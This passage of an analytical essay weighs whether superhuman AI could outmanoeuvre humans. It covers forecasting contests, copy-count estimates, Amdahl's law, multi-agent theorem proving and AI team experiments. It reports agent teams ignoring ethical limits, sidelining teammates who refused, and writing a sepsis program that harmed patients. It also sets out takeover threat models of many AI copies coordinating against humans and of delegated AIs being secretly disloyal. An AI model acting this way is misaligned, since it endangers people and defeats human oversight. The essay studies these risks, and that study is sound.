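| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate. The scale is logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability the bots did.

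In spring 2026 the teams answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between the teams that summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine of the ten in spring.

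People and AI systems also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes a tournament in which humans came first and second and an AI came third. By 20 August, a bot led the summer contest with 661 points to the best human's 621, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that no AI had won the Cup before.

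A third comparison supports the same conclusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions about data such as share prices. By July, one system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

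Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems haven't equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. It also argues that an AI that follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, and it admits that its sample is small.

### Is the tie a ceiling?

These results have two possible explanations. People may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case AI will stop improving at about their level. Or AI may be on its way to surpassing people, and the 2026 contests happened to take place when the two were about equal.

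The scores don't yet show which of these explanations is right. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 but only one more by summer. Wilson found that the last change was too small to distinguish from chance, so the apparent ceiling may not be real. The summer figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been several points better than the other. Chess programs also spent decades within the human range before they exceeded it.

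The tie does show some headroom, however small. Two teams with the same information and no room to improve would give the same probabilities, and these teams often didn't. Suppose one team gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 80%. On a logarithmic scale, their average forecast of 70% scores about one point more than the midpoint of the two teams' scores if the event happens, and about six points more if it doesn't. The average forecast scores above that midpoint whenever the teams disagree, so if the teams are tied overall, averaging their forecasts is better than relying on either team.

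This establishes room for an improvement of perhaps a point or two, which is much smaller than the gap between a grandmaster and a beginner. The key question, according to Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, is whether there are limits that neither people nor AI can pass, and nobody knows where those limits are.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has matched a team of trained people without clearly overtaking it. The Cup victory was over individuals, in a contest short enough for luck to matter a great deal. But a 20-point gap closed within about a year of their prediction, so it would be risky to assume the prediction will last.

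Even a decisive AI victory in these contests would not affect much of Barak and Edelman's argument. Metaculus's spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, all had answers by May. Forecasts for five or ten years ahead can't be scored until that time has passed.

Strategists also need to answer conditional questions, such as how a shopkeeper's rival would respond if the shopkeeper cut prices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how well this carries over to other kinds. A traditional question might ask whether the Democrats will win the next election, while a conditional question might ask how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Answers to conditional questions are hard to score because the shopkeeper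 either cuts prices or doesn't, and never sees what would have happened otherwise.

### From forecasts to decisions

A good strategist has to forecast well, think of plans worth considering, and drop a first idea when a better one turns up. Forecasting contests like the Metaculus Cup don't test the last two skills, because the organisers write the questions. An AI could therefore match the best forecasters and still be a poor planner.

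Even so, a weakness of that kind would show only how far AI had come, not how much room there is above humans. The forecasting bots were also far behind professional forecasters a year before they matched them.

A strategist also has to persuade other people to carry out the plan. The economist Joshua Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models an organisation in which managers make several connected decisions. The organisation gains α when a decision is right for the outside world, and γ when two decisions fit together. If both strategists can give orders, and both want a decision to suit the outside world, the AI does better than the human when:

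α × (ν_AI − ν_H) + γ × (N_AI − N_H) > 0

Here ν is the chance that a strategist makes the right choice, and N is the number of pairs of decisions that fit together under that strategist.

When the strategist can only give advice, the result also depends on whether managers follow it. In one of Gans's examples, the AI is right 85% of the time and the human strategist 70%, but managers follow the AI's advice 60% of the time and the human's 90%. Otherwise they use their own judgement. The table shows how likely the final decision is to be right, under Gans's formula, for managers of different ability.

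| How often managers are right without advice | Decision is right with an AI adviser | Decision is right with a human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 66% |
| 40% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 75% | 69% |

When managers are poor judges of advice, the better strategist produces worse decisions, because ignoring good advice then does more harm. An AI could have much better judgement than people and still be unable to use it until they trusted it.

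Gans assumes that AI does better where data is plentiful and that humans do better where decisions depend on intuition. He concedes that this division comes largely from stereotypes about people and machines. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how good an AI's judgement could become.

It does identify a kind of headroom that doesn't depend on seeing far ahead. A strategist can add value through the second term of the formula, by making decisions fit together, even without knowing more than the managers do. In Gans's example of a retail chain, someone who knows less about shop design than the managers can still help by making sure the shops suit their towns. An AI could explain a plan to the heads of marketing, operations and research in separate meetings at the same time and answer each one's objections, which a human chief executive can't do.

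## Would an AI have numbers, institutions and time of its own?

An AI model is software, so its owner can copy it, run it on faster hardware and train it on much of what people have written. It wouldn't have to start from nothing as early humans did. This weakens the argument for a higher bar, which assumes that an AI would bring little besides better strategy, while humans would keep the numbers, institutions and time that helped them rise.

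### How many copies could run at once?

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a model has enough hardware to run a great many copies. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky estimated how many in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, adapting his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

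Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second to run:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 1,000 times Google's staff. Karnofsky thinks that many copies could defeat humanity even if none were smarter than a person.

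Both inputs are rough estimates. Oddly, if an AI takes less computing power to train, its owner can run fewer copies of it, because there is less hardware to reuse.

| Operations used in training | Copies the same computing power could run for a year |
|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky's assumption) | 300 million |
| 10^29 | 30 million |
| 10^28 | 3 million |
| 10^27 | 300,000 |

Karnofsky assumed an AI arriving around 2036, and his figure for training compute was ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available by then. An AI that arrived sooner would probably use less. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Three million copies at that speed could do as much thinking as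 30 million to 300 million people, so Amodei's estimate may be close to Karnofsky's.

Current prices provide another check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents worked on a mathematical proof for 28.7 hours and wrote about two billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. At the $40 per million output tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that comes to $80,000, or about $2.80 an hour for each agent. A million such agents would cost about $24 billion a year, which a few very large companies could afford. Karnofsky's 300 million would cost about $7 trillion a year. These sums leave out the cost of the text the agents read, but they use the public price, which a model's owner doesn't have to pay.

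The number of copies could also grow. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money for more hardware and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have.

A copy of an AI that spends its day on a customer's accounts isn't adding to the AI's own strength. Grace argues that the danger depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, and on how much of it serves their own goals instead of the tasks people give them. A million copies are also less useful than a million different people for finding a good plan, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

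### What faster thinking gains

Suppose a project takes human researchers 100 days, of which they spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for laboratory results. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast does the thinking in less than a day, but it still waits 10 days for the results. It finishes about nine times sooner, not 100 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

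Here f is the share of the time that people spend thinking, and s is how many times faster the AI thinks.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if the AI thinks 10 times as fast | Speed-up if it thinks 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5 times | 9 times |
| 99% | 9 times | 50 times |

Mathematics is close to the bottom row because it needs almost no experiments, but Grace expects medicine to speed up much less. Much of politics and war also involves waiting. An AI can draft a treaty in seconds, but the other government may take months to reply.

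An AI with many copies could use the time to prepare for each possible reply or work on other projects. It could also run a thousand experiments at once if it had a thousand laboratories, but a country can't hold a thousand elections at once to see which campaign works best.

Speed helps most when an opponent has to respond quickly, as the blitz games against Leela showed. People can also buy speed. Anthropic sells a version of its latest model that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

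The pace of events may not always depend on how quickly people react. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will consist only of AI agents, because agents will do the work faster or more cheaply than people. Existing institutions rely on people being able to supervise events at human speed. An AI would spend less time waiting if it mostly dealt with other AIs.

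### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People gained their power by building on what earlier generations had learned, and an AI can learn much of that knowledge in training. Barak and Edelman estimate that the average worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year. At that rate, a person would need half a million years to take in the trillion tokens they expect a future AI to learn from.

Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and coordinating with one another. If so, the importance of culture in the human rise wouldn't reassure us much, because an AI could inherit that culture and perhaps use it better.

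Grace is also unsure about this, because people learn a lot by copying habits and working alongside others, and some knowledge exists only in objects. For example, a factory's owner benefits from the work of the people who designed it, even if nobody could explain every decision they made. An AI that had only read the internet would miss this kind of knowledge, though Grace thinks it could probably learn it if people gave it the opportunities humans have.

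Strategists may depend on unwritten knowledge more than most people do. A diplomat knows which ministers keep their promises and which general the president listens to, and has good reasons not to publish this. An AI could gather such knowledge on the job, but Barak and Edelman expect it to acquire many of its basic abilities in training, because it will see much less text afterwards.

Grace expects a moderately superhuman AI to add its discoveries to the stock of knowledge that everyone shares, much as a household sells its labour instead of trying to build its own economy. The AI's rivals could then use them too.

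### A thousand agents and one theorem

The best evidence about how well AI agents work together comes from mathematics. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released a formalised version, written so that a computer can check every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days in the programming language Lean, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

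The agents needed something like an institution, and people had to build it for them. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the researcher, Tianyi Peng, had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me kept a map of which statements depended on which, so that an agent could see what to prove next. It also described each theorem in ordinary language, which helped agents find and reuse one another's work. Peng's laboratory at Columbia describes the platform as a place where people and AI agents can work on parts of a project in parallel (DAPLab, 2026).

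By November, AI agents needed less help. The 1,000 agents in Martin's experiment produced their own proof of the theorem in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. Anthropic made one agent the leader and the other 999 its helpers, and gave them a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work.

They finished about nine times sooner than the first team, but this doesn't show how much the extra agents helped. They also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the first proof. Adding agents also caused practical problems. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

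Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project. About 100 mathematicians had written some 15,000 pages to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which formalised the proof in 24 days. The work exposed many small mistakes in the published arguments and 34 problems that were more noteworthy. One concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

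In both projects, Lean rejected any step that didn't follow from the ones before. The first Fermat proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. If nobody checked them and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the proof would have only about a 5% chance of being sound. With Lean checking each step, mistakes could only slow an agent down, however many it made.

Software offers a similar check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux operating system.

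Strategists have no such checker or accurate simulator. Proving theorems is also easier to divide among agents, because a proved theorem stays proved whatever the other agents do, whereas a threat that makes sense on its own may ruin another agent's negotiation. Unlike theorem provers, strategists also face opponents who try to make their plans fail.

TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* adds that verifying a known result is easier than discovering a new one. This limits what the two projects show, but AI can do more than verify. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. The lack of a checker is a more serious obstacle for strategy, since mathematicians can check even new proofs.

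### When safety is nobody's job

On tasks where no checker catches every error, teams of agents share some human failings. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten were business-advice tasks and two were software tasks, and in each, a commercial goal conflicted with an ethical one. The teams did better than the single agents on the commercial goals and worse on the ethical ones.

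Agents in the teams tended to focus on their own part of the job and overlook the ethical limits on the whole. In the business tasks, when some agents refused to take part in a harmful proposal, their teammates stopped emailing them and continued without them.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, since even one that caught exactly 95% of cases and treated nobody without sepsis would cost about $1,445 a patient.

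Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues blamed diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they noticed. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to four points and was no longer statistically significant.

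The explanation worked less well on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams again tended to leave problems to others, but this clearly explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at three points. We therefore can't infer how well a model's copies will work together from its general ability.

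These results count against Grace's guess that AI systems would be superhumanly good at coordinating. A plan for gaining power could fail as the sepsis program did, because every agent did its part but none checked whether the parts worked together.

Relying on this for long would be a mistake. A simple remedy reliably helped the teams, in which the manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. Teams organised this way were about as safe as single agents on most tests, whereas group chats and most kinds of peer review didn't reliably help. If agents can take responsibility for safety when someone assigns it, they could presumably do the same for another goal.

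Many developers also use teams of agents where they don't need them. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that a single agent would often do better, although this may change as models improve. So an AI with a million copies of itself might do best using far fewer of them on any one plan.

### Who decides what an AI gets?

The agents numbered 1,000 but owned nothing. Anthropic kept each one in a separate computing environment without internet access, and a program checked every command before it ran.

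People's power depends heavily on what society lets them do, such as vote, own property or run a company. Grace points out that an AI may have none of these rights. It probably won't receive wages either, since it doesn't need them to do the work, so the money it earns will go to its owners. Even a brilliant AI investor could then make its owners rich without gaining anything for itself.

AI systems are also handicapped by distrust, because employers can't be sure what an AI values and so have a reason to prefer a person or a simpler program when the results are similar. Grace imagines a world where AI systems can't own property and nearly everyone is suspicious of them, but they are very persuasive. The main danger in that world is that people will choose to give them power.

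Karnofsky expects people to give AI systems a great deal of access because it will be profitable. Companies might let them make high-level decisions, and armies might let them operate drones. Each of these choices could be sensible on its own, but together they could give AI systems more resources than anyone meant to hand over. Karnofsky accepts that switching off the servers would make things harder for a hostile AI, but he doubts that it would be enough once there were many copies in many places.

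His argument assumes that the copies would work together against humans. Kokotajlo holds a similar view. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined a few companies each running a million copies of their best AIs. He thought perhaps ten minds would then decide almost everything, because all the copies of a model would share its values.

Copies have the same training but different instructions and experiences. One copy might negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents running on the same model behaved differently when they were in charge of safety. Copies with different roles might still have the same long-term goals, however.

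AIs from rival companies would have even less in common. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and result. They do worse when they treat each other as equals with their own goals and nobody in charge. Some people therefore hope that rival AIs would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs collectively prefer cooperating with each other to cooperating with us. They could cooperate without agreeing on everything, as Cortés and the Tlaxcalans did.

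### Humans with AI of their own

Comparing an AI with unaided humans is misleading, because people will have AI too. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI-run firm to have no great lead, because they think skill brings little advantage in long-term planning.

Grace similarly argues that the meaning of "human level" changes as tools improve. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one with an image generator in late 2022. If such tools cut the AI's skill gap in the illustrative model from 1 to 0.5, its chance of winning in the skill-heavy version would fall from 62% to 38%.

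Tools could also make people harder to attack. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help programmers prove that important software has no security holes. The formalised theorems make this more plausible because they show that AI can now write and check enormous proofs. But programmers must also state exactly what "secure" means for a real system, which is harder than stating Fermat's theorem.

An AI that acts for itself would keep some advantages over a person with tools. Grace notes that such an AI knows its final goal at every step, while a tool knows only its part of the job. It also doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. Grace thinks this matters little for large, slow tasks such as advanced science, but could matter a lot when a strategic situation changes quickly.

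A reader of Grace's essay went further, arguing that if an AI is better than a human, then two AIs are better than a human and an AI. The reader added that two AIs can talk to each other much faster, which makes the human a "third wheel".

Chess provides some support. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a computer consistently beat computers playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. They can answer that winning a chess game is a short-term goal by their definition, so chess is weak evidence about who should run a company for ten years. Still, the chess teams show that a partnership can work well for years and then stop being useful as the machines improve.

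The more a human insists on checking, the more they slow the team down. Suppose an AI needs a minute for each decision and a manager needs an hour to review it. If the manager reviews everything, 100 decisions take more than four days of non-stop work. If the manager reviews only one in 100, the same 100 decisions take less than three hours, and the team almost keeps up with an AI that works alone.

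The other 99 decisions then depend on the AI's loyalty. Karnofsky thinks humans would be in most trouble if the AIs they relied on were coordinating with the hostile ones. People who delegate enough to keep pace with an AI opponent may not find out whether their own AI is loyal until it is too late to take the decisions back.
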